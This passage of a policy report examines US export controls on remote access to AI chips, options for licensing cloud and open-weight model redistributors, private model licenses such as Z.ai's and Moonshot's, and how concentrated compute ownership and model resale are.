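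Holland & Knight adds a sixth destination, the United Arab Emirates, where only transactions among certain preapproved entities are exempt from the requirement. BIS's summary lists only the other five.

Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without this license if the supplier reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, the report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any other users, and must give each product's export classification, name, stock number, TPP, quantity and transaction date. This gives BIS a running record of who is receiving chips, so the arrangement resembles registration more than licensing.

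An American cloud company in Malaysia therefore has an advantage over a Malaysian competitor, which must wait for a license for the same servers. The American company still needs a license if it gives covered companies more computing power than the threshold allows. Its advantage may not last, since President Trump has talked about restricting the data centers that American companies run abroad. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear what policy might follow.

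#### The exemption for recommender systems

A supplier can use the exemption for commercial recommender systems only if it reports the customer, the computing power provided and the checks it carried out. Katten points out that the regulation exempts these systems, but the explanation published with it says that operators serving them need a license after 90 days. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

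### Whether the Commerce Department has this authority

For years BIS had told cloud companies that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, reasoning that the provider ships no equipment, software or technology to the user. An industry renting chips to Chinese companies grew up around this guidance. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review.

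BIS now relies on American chips remaining subject to export rules after they leave the country. Those rules already require authorization for some changes in how an item is used, and call such a change a *transfer (in-country)* even if the item never moves. If a data center switches its chips from Spanish customers to a Chinese AI developer, BIS treats that as a transfer that needs a license. On this view, BIS is still regulating the chips rather than a service.

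The objection is that this in practice licenses a service, since a foreign operator may need US permission to serve a foreign customer even though no equipment changes hands. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access through cloud services, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS could answer that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, to avoid lawsuits. Still, it is awkward for BIS to claim this power under existing law after supporting a bill to grant it.

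BIS also reinterpreted an older rule, which caused more surprise. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a covered country. BIS now says those words always included shipments to a data center outside those countries if a company headquartered in one of them bought the chips or was the data center's main remote user. Companies that understood the rule differently may have been breaking it for three years, and BIS says violators should report themselves. National Law Review calls the interpretation retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

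Some parts of the rule could be valid even if others are not. BIS has a strong basis for requiring a license for a new shipment that the seller knows will serve a Chinese developer, since export rules have long restricted sales according to their intended use. Its basis is weaker for data centers that bought their chips lawfully and only took on a new customer. It is weakest for the years before 2026, when BIS's own guidance suggested the opposite.

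Companies may find it hard to get a court to settle this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the statute under which courts usually review federal agencies' decisions. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Many companies will apply for a license anyway, because they depend on BIS for future chips.

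*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. BIS must now decide applications case by case under a rule that other officials wrote.

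#### The defense bill

Congress may soon give BIS clearer authority. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers have agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions on remote access to chips in overseas data centers, to the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave his approval on December 3, 2026. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure is likely to become law.

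But as of December 4, neither chamber had voted on the final package and its text was not yet public, so the law is unchanged for now. Even if the package passes, its effect will depend heavily on the wording. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a separate bill passed by the House, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That could cover renting computing power itself, in which case BIS would no longer need to describe a new customer as a transfer of chips. A narrower provision might support only the controls on overseas data centers, and a law that applied only to future conduct would not settle what companies were required to do before it took effect.

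### Selling H200s to China

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was preparing to restrict rentals, it was approving direct sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the policy for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits.

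The new policy set conditions for the seller, the buyer and an outside laboratory. As published in the Federal Register (2026), the seller must show that:

- American customers can still get the chips without unusual delays, and factories will not divert capacity from them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States;
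- the buyer will check its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access;
- an independent laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

Several of these conditions concern American supply more than Chinese misuse. If Nvidia ships 600,000 H200s to American customers, it can send up to 300,000 to China, regardless of how capable the Chinese buyers already are. The customer checks target misuse more directly, but they rely on buyers such as Alibaba to screen their own cloud users. US officials can inspect companies in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation, so they would struggle to find out whether the screening worked.

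The public usually cannot see who applies for or receives an export license, because the law keeps this information confidential. But on November 19, 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications for China. The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is about 26% of the chips requested, but BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest, since applications can also be pending or withdrawn.

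The exact total was 879,868 chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists some of the largest approvals. Nvidia could sell 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD could sell similar numbers of a comparable chip to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The ride-hailing company Didi could buy 75,000 chips from AMD and 24,780 from Nvidia. These four groups account for more than half the total. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS limited how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier, although the conditions above include no such number.

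The House Foreign Affairs Committee criticized the approvals because Alibaba and Tencent are on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. It also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales. BIS could still legally grant the approvals, because case-by-case review required it to weigh the risks but did not dictate its decision.

A license permits a sale but does not require it, so the approvals do not show how many chips reached China. The records listed these orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling licensed H200s there.

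These decisions show how much the outcome depends on official discretion. One approval allowed a Chinese company to own 75,000 H200s, about 100 times the computing power at which a foreign data center now needs a license to rent chips to it. Each decision may have had its own justification, but a low threshold only determines which transactions officials review, and they still decide how much computing power to allow.

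The AI Overwatch Act would reduce that discretion. It would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Kasanmascheff reports that the bill, as introduced in the House, would also give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS approved certain licenses, and that Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking them. Lawmakers would no longer learn of large approvals months afterward.

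### Customer checks inside the United States

None of these licenses applies to chips rented inside the United States. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have covered such rentals by requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The customers themselves would not have had to apply to the government.

The proposal would have required providers to determine whether each new customer was American or foreign. They would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, and verify the customer's identity. Each year they would have had to certify to the Commerce Department that their procedures were working. The rule would have regulated few firms, but those firms would have had to question a great many customers, because the identity checks had no size threshold and would have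 covered a foreign student renting one server as well as a company renting thousands.

A separate duty, aimed at large customers, would have required providers to tell the Commerce Department within 15 days about any foreign customer's transaction that could lead to the training of a large AI model usable for malicious cyber activity. The report would not have stopped the training, but after an investigation the department could have restricted or banned cloud accounts for particular foreign customers or for customers in particular countries.

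Foreign resellers were the hardest part of the proposal. An American provider may sell capacity to a company in Singapore, for example, that resells it under its own name, so the provider never deals with the final customer. The proposal required the provider to ensure that its foreign resellers ran the same checks and to drop those that did not. The provider would have had to police businesses it did not own, and could have faced penalties for failing to do so.

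The Commerce Department took comments until April 2024 but has not issued a final rule, so these duties are not in force. The duty to report large training runs depended on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks are based on an order that Trump signed in January 2021 and has left in place, so the department could still finish that part without new legislation. For now, a Chinese company can rent chips in an American data center without an export license or a report to the government, unless another restriction applies, such as sanctions or the rules on military use.

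## Who counts as a model redistributor, and how one would be licensed

A company can use an advanced model without renting chips by buying access from a model redistributor. The redistributor might be Amazon, a specialized hosting company or a small office in Beijing that sells American models against their developers' wishes. Licensing would suit some of these suppliers much better than others, depending on what they know about their customers and who can stop them from selling access.

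### Six kinds of supplier

| Supplier | What it knows about its customers | Can the developer cut it off? | Could a license bind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace selling a model under contract | Accounts, payments and usage | Yes, by ending the contract | Yes |
| Routing service that offers many models | Accounts, payments and the requests it forwards | Only from models that the developer controls | Yes, if the law counts forwarding |
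| Application built on a model | Its own users and what they do in the product | Yes, unless the model has open weights | In principle, but there are a great many of them |
| Host that runs open weights | Accounts, payments and usage | No, though it can sue over the terms of use | Yes, where it has staff, servers or customers |
| Site that distributes weights | Often little more than an account name | The developer can remove its own files, but not other people's copies | It could be made to screen downloads, but not later use |
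| Unauthorized reseller | Payments and requests, which it has no reason to share | Yes, one account at a time, once the developer finds it | No, because it would not apply |

The sales contract doesn't always show who controls access. On Amazon's Bedrock service, models from AI21 Labs "are sold by AI21 Labs" under AI21's terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. A law that licensed only sellers would cover AI21 but miss Amazon, which runs the service. Databricks, a data platform, instead offers Moonshot AI's Kimi models as its own product, and its terms forbid customers from using the models' output to build competing models.

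A routing service, such as OpenRouter, gives customers one account for many models and forwards each request to a host, a company that runs the chosen model. Willison (2026) noted in *27th July 2026* that OpenRouter offered Kimi K3 from seven hosts by that date. Those hosts may see only OpenRouter's account, so OpenRouter can have the best record of who the customer is. In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens (word fragments) OpenRouter processed, according to National Law Review.

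Application makers can also act as gatekeepers. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, can suspend customers or individual users under its *Master Services Agreement* if it sees a credible risk of harm. Developers also use contracts to stop their customers from becoming resellers. xAI, for example, forbids its customers to sell, rent or lease its services.

A developer has less control over a model once it publishes the weights. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, and hosts such as Featherless now sell access to it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lets publishers approve each person who downloads their files. Its record for *GLM-5.3* (2026) shows that Z.ai left this setting off and that the model has been downloaded 442,064 times. The model's page also lists 37 compressed versions posted by other people. All of these copies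 would still work if Z.ai removed its files.

Unauthorized resellers serve customers whom the developer has refused. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Anthropic's Claude. Some resellers charge as little as a tenth of the official price, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. China's Ministry of State Security has warned customers that these resellers may give them a different model from the one they paid for and may keep their data. A public list of licensed resellers would help honest buyers avoid these businesses, but it would do little to stop buyers who knowingly use them.

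### A working definition

The license for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* contains much of a usable definition of a model redistributor. It defines "Model as a Service" as giving a third party access to a model in a way that allows "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". It excludes products that use a model only within specific features, and businesses that only relay requests to another host. The second exclusion makes sense for Moonshot, which can deal with the host. But a regulator would want to include relay businesses, because they may be the only party that knows who the customer is.

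A definition for a public license could therefore read:

> A model redistributor is a firm that gives customers outside its corporate group access to a running AI model that another firm developed, or to a modified version of it, and lets those customers meaningfully control the model's inputs, settings or training data. A firm can be a redistributor whether it runs the model itself or forwards requests to someone who does.

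The word "running" excludes sites that only distribute files, because a duty to screen downloads would be a different kind of rule. A license limited to large firms would also need a size threshold. Sales of model access would be a better measure than total revenue, which could bring in a supermarket chain with a small hosting business.

#### A software firm that embeds a model

An accounting program that uses Claude to sort receipts is outside the definition because its customers cannot use Claude for anything else. If its developer adds a chat box that sends any question to Claude, customers control the inputs. A regulator could ask whether a customer could use the product instead of buying access to the model directly.

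Coding tools are harder to classify because, although they are finished products, they accept almost any instruction involving software, including a request to break into someone else's network. A regulator could reasonably exempt a toolmaker whose product runs on a closed model, since the model's developer or a cloud provider can still monitor the traffic. The argument for an exemption is much weaker if the toolmaker hosts open weights itself, because no company upstream can monitor the traffic.

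#### One account shared among subsidiaries

A manufacturer that lets its 12 subsidiaries use one account is not a redistributor under this definition, because they belong to the same group. But the law must define which companies count as part of a group. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) points out that Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3 refers to "affiliates" without defining the word. The Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines.

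If the law counts only majority-owned subsidiaries as part of a manufacturer, then a manufacturer that gives access to a joint venture it owns equally with another company becomes a redistributor. A size threshold could exempt such small cases from licensing. The seller should still have to ask which subsidiaries will use the account, since the manufacturer could otherwise pass the model to one that the seller would have refused.

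#### A host with no contract

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, gives up training its own model and uses its 4,000 rented chips to host GLM-5.3. It downloads the weights and starts selling access without contacting the developer, Z.ai. Larkfield still meets the definition, which does not require a contract with the developer. A rule that relied on developers to supervise their resellers would not cover it.

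The November 2026 remote-access rule also covers computing power used to supply models to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Larkfield's landlord, a data center in Spain, might therefore already need a US export license if most of Larkfield's customers were Chinese companies.

### Licenses, registers and sanctions

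Few existing or proposed schemes require redistributors to get a government license. The US government briefly required licenses for access to two models, but imposed the requirement on their developer. China combines a demanding filing process for models with lighter registration for applications that call them. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, asks for disclosure of ownership. The Lawfare article calls for the government to use its existing powers to penalize or sanction resellers, without creating a new license.

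#### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed export licenses before making its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models available to any foreign person, according to National Law Review. Anthropic had released both models days earlier. A second letter, on June 26, exempted "certain trusted partners". The government did not publish either letter. Access to Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

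Such an order can also affect cloud marketplaces, because they need the developer's permission to sell its models. It would not affect a host that had already downloaded open weights.

The department's authority is also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the order fit awkwardly with export rules about the "release" of controlled technology. BIS had said that potential access is not a release, yet the order applied to the models themselves rather than to particular outputs. In principle, the department could instead have added the models to its list of controlled items, as the AI Diffusion Rule had done with model weights.

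#### Access tiers run by developers

Developers already decide who may use their models, much as a licensing authority would. They differ in how they treat Chinese customers, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). Google permits services in Singapore and Hong Kong but bans *distillation*, the use of a model's output to train a rival. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections. In June 2026, it suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba on suspicion of distillation. Anthropic limits access in mainland China and Hong Kong.

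Governments have begun to influence which customers AI companies accept. According to National Law Review, OpenAI reportedly gave the US government the right to approve certain customers. A licensing law could build on such arrangements by requiring cloud providers to apply the developer's access tiers. Otherwise, a customer the developer refused could try each marketplace in turn. The law would also need to give rejected customers a way to appeal, since private companies have little reason to offer one.

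#### China's two lists

China requires providers to file generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Applications that only call a model someone else has filed can complete a lighter registration with local regulators. In 2025, 446 services completed filing and 330 applications or functions completed registration, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). At the end of that year, the totals were 748 filings and 435 registrations.

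Another 48 services and 46 applications followed in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert counted 72 more services and 49 more applications in March and April, bringing the totals to 868 filed services and 530 registered applications.

The filing process takes long enough to suggest that officials examine the filings. In Beijing it takes two months on average, even after the city introduced individual guidance to speed it up, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The two lists let China concentrate on the model and ask less of the many businesses that use it. According to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an older rule has since 2023 also required companies that offer certain AI-generated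 content services, and the "technical supporters" that supply them, to file their algorithms.

The list of registered applications is shorter than the list of filed services, which is strange because one popular model can support thousands of applications. Many may fall outside the rule because they have no influence on public opinion, but others have probably failed to register. In the first phase of a 2026 clean-up campaign, regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke various rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is about ten times as many as both lists contained at the end of April. Even a light duty creates a lot of enforcement work when it applies to every application.

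#### Disclosure down the chain

The Atlantic Council proposes requiring AI resellers and business customers to disclose who owns them, at every stage of the sales chain. For example, a developer might sell through a cloud provider to a software distributor in Singapore, which sells to a local company with a Chinese parent. Today, the developer may know only who the distributor is. Under the proposal, the seller could learn about the parent and decide whether to serve the company. Resellers would not need anyone's permission to operate.

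The proposal draws on the Atlantic Council's study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024. Spyware companies often set up foreign subsidiaries to get around restrictions. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used one to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council concludes that governments should regulate the whole market instead of pursuing one company at a time, and should track executives and owners who reappear at new companies.

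This history is good evidence that lists of banned companies go out of date, but weaker evidence that ownership disclosure would work, since a company willing to create a subsidiary to avoid a rule may also conceal who owns it. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. A disclosure requirement would probably not have stopped whoever opened those accounts. Disclosure should work better with established distributors, which have contracts and reputations to lose.

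The Atlantic Council's plan would also lose the main advantage of licensing a few firms, because it would cover small resellers and ordinary business customers as well as the largest clouds. Somebody would have to collect and check a very large number of ownership records.

#### Using existing powers

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, by Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (published on the legal site Lawfare in November 2026), argues that the US government already has the tools to go after unauthorized resellers. Using them has an advantage over licensing, because the government can act against a business that would never apply for a license.

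Similar proposals target the Chinese laboratories that benefit from copying American models. An article in Just Security recommends escalating in phases, through the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, and through sanctions under emergency powers. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) also proposes using existing law to sanction laboratories for industrial-scale fraud. It would leave ordinary distillation alone because every AI laboratory uses it.

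These penalties would hurt a large laboratory that needs foreign chips and investors. A reseller with a few employees, Chinese customers and no American assets has much less to lose, and its owners can start again under another name. Action against the larger businesses that supply or pay such resellers might therefore achieve more, but it would require evidence that those businesses knew what they were supporting.

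### Z.ai's private license

Z.ai has written a rule for GLM-5.3 that works much like a license for very large redistributors. Most of the text follows the MIT license, a standard set of terms that lets people use, change and sell software freely. Z.ai added one condition. A company "must pass Z.AI's security review" before using the model commercially if two things are true of it and its affiliates:

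- at least one of them runs a Model as a Service business;
- their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months.

The clause, which Brand and Lambert quote, also lets Z.ai "reasonably" determine the scope and method of the review. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the definition of Model as a Service excludes embedded products and mere relaying, as Moonshot's does.

The condition depends on what kind of company the user is, so it covers more than hosting. Amazon would need to pass the review even to use GLM-5.3 in its own shopping assistant, because another part of the group runs Bedrock. A retailer with the same revenue but no model-hosting business could use GLM-5.3 without a review.

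Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities had developed faster than the company expected. It held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A review of the largest hosts could check their customer screening before they offered these abilities to millions of people.

The $10 billion threshold is seriously flawed because it exempts even a small host with two engineers and no staff to check customers, while the companies above it probably have the largest security departments in the industry. Z.ai would also be judging companies that may compete with its own hosting business, with no outside body to hear an appeal. If a host ignored the clause, Z.ai could sue but could not switch off the host's copy. The condition does not apply to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai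 released under the ordinary MIT license. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the main model.

Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 has a threshold of $20 million, 500 times lower. Larger hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but the license does not mention a security review. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud that resells models exceeds it. Larkfield pays about $17 million in rent every three months, so it would have to earn far more than $20 million a year to break even. It would need an agreement to host Kimi K3 but could host GLM-5.3 without telling anyone.

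Moonshot's approach also restores some of the control that developers lose when they publish weights, because Moonshot can set conditions for hosts that sign an agreement and threaten to end the deal. A government could use such agreements to identify the larger hosts, but it would then depend on a Chinese company's commercial records, which the US government is unlikely to consider sufficient.

### The dispute over hosts of open weights

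The investor Bill Gurley has argued that treating open models as a danger to be licensed and contained goes against the free-market principles behind American innovation, Fedasiuk reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models when they are cheaper than American ones. A license could reduce those savings because it would add a fixed cost that Amazon could easily absorb but a new host might not, leaving customers with fewer suppliers and higher prices.

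Opponents can also argue that a license would be futile because anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can run it privately, and no host will see what they do. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, accepts that a system focused only on the largest clouds would leave much open-weight use ungoverned. He also finds that none of the 20 controls he examined is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

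People disagree about how dangerous these models are. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August 2026 that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest in the question because it sells closed models that compete with open ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be overstated, citing a joint US and UK evaluation of Kimi K3.

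Anthropic's later test of GLM-5.3 supports Brockman's concern, though Anthropic has the same commercial interest. Anthropic gave several models 100 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of its trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to results quoted by Willison. The earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. GLM-5.3's rate is close to Mythos Preview's, and its improvement from zero suggests that it can do something GLM-5.2 could not.

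The best argument that licensing redistributors would not be futile is that most people cannot easily run the largest open models. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the uncompressed model needs at least three servers, or 24 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $48 an hour even if only one person uses it. Most users will therefore go to a host, which can spread the cost over many customers.

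A host can also apply controls that still work after the model is changed. Someone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but if the model runs on a host's servers, the host can still check who the customer is, limit usage, look for signs of an attack and close the account. Ansari finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of his 20 controls, though it may not be reliable enough for a regulator. These controls depend on the host's cooperation, and a license would give it a reason to cooperate.

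Requirements to detect misuse of hosted models also reduce privacy. A cloud provider can identify the customer behind a large training run without reading much of the customer's data, but a provider that hosts a model may have to examine individual requests, which can contain medical questions or company secrets. It must also do this for a huge number of small requests, many sent by other software.

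A license for hosts could therefore make attacks harder for people with little money or skill, but it would not keep the model from a well-funded group. It will also become less useful as people compress models to run on cheaper machines, as they have already done with GLM-5.3. These limits are reasons for a narrower license than either Gurley's opponents or Z.ai's revenue threshold would suggest. It could apply to hosts of any size that offer a model above a tested level of dangerous ability. Under Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 might need a licensed host, while GLM-5.2 would not. A public body would have to test each important model soon after its release, since hosts can begin selling access the same day.

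## How concentrated compute buying and model resale are

The case for licensing a few firms depends on the claim that they account for most of the risky activity. Sales figures show the largest firms' share of buying and reselling. It is harder to tell whether most of the danger also comes from them, and experience with American gun shops suggests that it may not.

The simplest measure of concentration is the *top-firm share*, the combined market share of the largest one, three or five firms. It doesn't show how those firms divide the market, so economists also use the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. If four firms have 25% each, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200, although the top-four share is 100% in both markets. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an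 index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Small firms barely affect the index. A hundred firms with a 0.1% share each add only one point to it, but a licensing authority that had to cover them would have a hundred more firms to find and inspect.

### Nvidia's customers

Nvidia reports the share of its revenue that comes from each direct customer above 10%, but does not name these customers. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, three customers provided 14%, 11% and 11% of revenue, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). Together, they accounted for about $42 billion.

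Nvidia's direct customers may not be the firms a license is meant for. In its filing for the previous quarter, Nvidia (2026) counts server builders and distributors as direct customers, along with cloud companies and AI developers that buy from it directly. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, where several big server builders are based, bought $27 billion of Nvidia's products that quarter, up from $12 billion the quarter before. Much of that equipment presumably went to data centers elsewhere.

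Customers' shares of Nvidia's revenue also swing a lot from quarter to quarter. Three customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, but only one customer exceeded 10% in the second quarter. So at least one of the three must have provided about a fifth of revenue in the first quarter and less than a tenth in the second. A license requirement based on a single quarter's purchases could miss a firm that took a huge delivery the quarter before.

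Nvidia's revenue has become more concentrated since fiscal 2023, but the share from its top two customers has recently fallen. TMTPost's *英伟达客户集中度持续上升，前三大客户收入占比达44%* (2026) reports that concentration keeps rising. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in fiscal 2023, the top two accounted for 36% in fiscal 2026, and the top three accounted for 44% in the first half of fiscal 2027. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* makes the same case. But the 44% figure covers three customers, while the 36% figure covers two. The top two accounted for only 31% in the first half of fiscal 2027 and 25% in the October quarter. Unpaid bills may suggest that concentration is still rising, since the five direct customers that owed Nvidia the most accounted for 70% of them in July, up from 56% in January, though slower payment could explain that as well as larger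 orders.

Nvidia also divides its data center sales by type of customer. The hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion in the October quarter, up 71% from a year earlier, while specialized AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, up 195%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The hyperscalers' share fell from 69% to 56%. That drop overstates how quickly chips are spreading to new buyers, because the hyperscalers' share was unusually high in the October 2025 quarter. Between the first halves of fiscal 2026 and 2027, it fell only from 58% to 56%. The second group is also so mixed that a few AI clouds could account for most of its purchases.

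Nvidia pays for some of this spread. Under agreements it introduced in 2026, selected AI clouds buy its equipment and Nvidia commits to renting the capacity, typically for six years, unless the clouds find customers who pay more. These commitments totaled $36 billion in July. In August, Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will be the tenant. According to Nvidia, many AI clouds and developers can't borrow enough to build at this scale on their own. If Nvidia withdrew this support, the hyperscalers' share would probably rise again.

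### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI computing power, converting different chips into equivalent numbers of H100s. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designs itself, which don't appear in Nvidia's sales.

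This helps explain how ownership could become more concentrated while Nvidia's sales did not. Another reason is that Epoch AI measures everything firms had accumulated by the end of 2025, while Nvidia reports what it sold in one quarter. If the smaller clouds keep their present share of Nvidia's sales, ownership may later become less concentrated.

If Google owns 25% of the world's AI compute and the other four hyperscalers split another 46% equally, they give a Herfindahl index of about 1,150, well below the 1,800 line, and smaller owners add little. But the number of licenses an authority would have to issue depends on those smaller owners, and Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown of them. Every million H100s they own could be divided among more than 1,300 firms with 758 chips each, the equivalent of the US remote-access threshold. A rule that licensed only the five largest owners would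 be simple to run but would leave out 29% of the world's AI compute.

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google's total includes chips it rents to cloud customers, and Meta rents some of its computing power from other companies. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the leading AI laboratories were not using most of the world's AI compute, though their share could become much larger within a few years. So the largest chip owners and the developers of the most capable models only partly overlap, and a license for large purchases would also cover much computing unrelated to frontier training.

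The wider cloud market is also concentrated. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. These three shares alone put the Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index at 1,410 or higher. But the figures include storage, websites and ordinary business software, so they are a better guide to who has cloud customers than to who rents out AI chips.

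### Who sells the models

Resale of Claude models through cloud marketplaces rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to the company's October 2026 share prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) explains that these three companies own the marketplaces, bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Four licenses, for Anthropic and these three partners, would therefore cover nearly all official first sales of Claude, but not what customers then do with it in their own products.

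Revenue is more spread out across end customers. In 2025, two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10%, and the top five provided about 25%. Three clouds account for 48% of sales, so at least one of them must exceed 10%. Anthropic must therefore be counting the companies that buy through the clouds as customers, rather than the clouds themselves.

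Anthropic reported nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion in its amended filing of November 2, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so its top five customers spent about $8.3 billion. It also reported that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 brought in at least $10 million. A regulator could check those 250 individually much more easily than all 11,900.

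Comparing these figures with OpenAI's is risky because the two companies have accounted for partner sales differently. Anthropic records the whole price of a sale through a cloud partner as revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, recorded 20% of it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Suppose each company sold $100 of access directly and its partners sold another $100. Half of Anthropic's reported revenue would come through partners, compared with a sixth of OpenAI's under its pre-2026 method.

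Concentration is much less clear among hosts of open-weight models, because they don't have to report sales to the developer or anyone else. The best-known usage figure, Chinese models' 61% share of OpenRouter's traffic, groups models by the country of their developer, so it doesn't show how many hosts ran them. OpenRouter also attracts customers who want to compare prices, and they probably use cheap open models more than most companies do. Nobody has published a Herfindahl index for these hosts, but the business is easy to enter, which suggests that the index would be lower than for the other links in the chain.

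### What tracing showed about gun dealers

A firm can make a large share of a market's sales and cause little of the resulting harm. The United States requires every gun dealer, large or small, to have a federal license and keep records of sales. When police recover a gun, they can ask the federal firearms bureau, the ATF, to trace it to the shop that first sold it. In *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000), the ATF reported that about 1.2% of dealers had sold 57% of the crime guns it traced to active dealers in 1998. About 86% of dealers had no guns traced to them.

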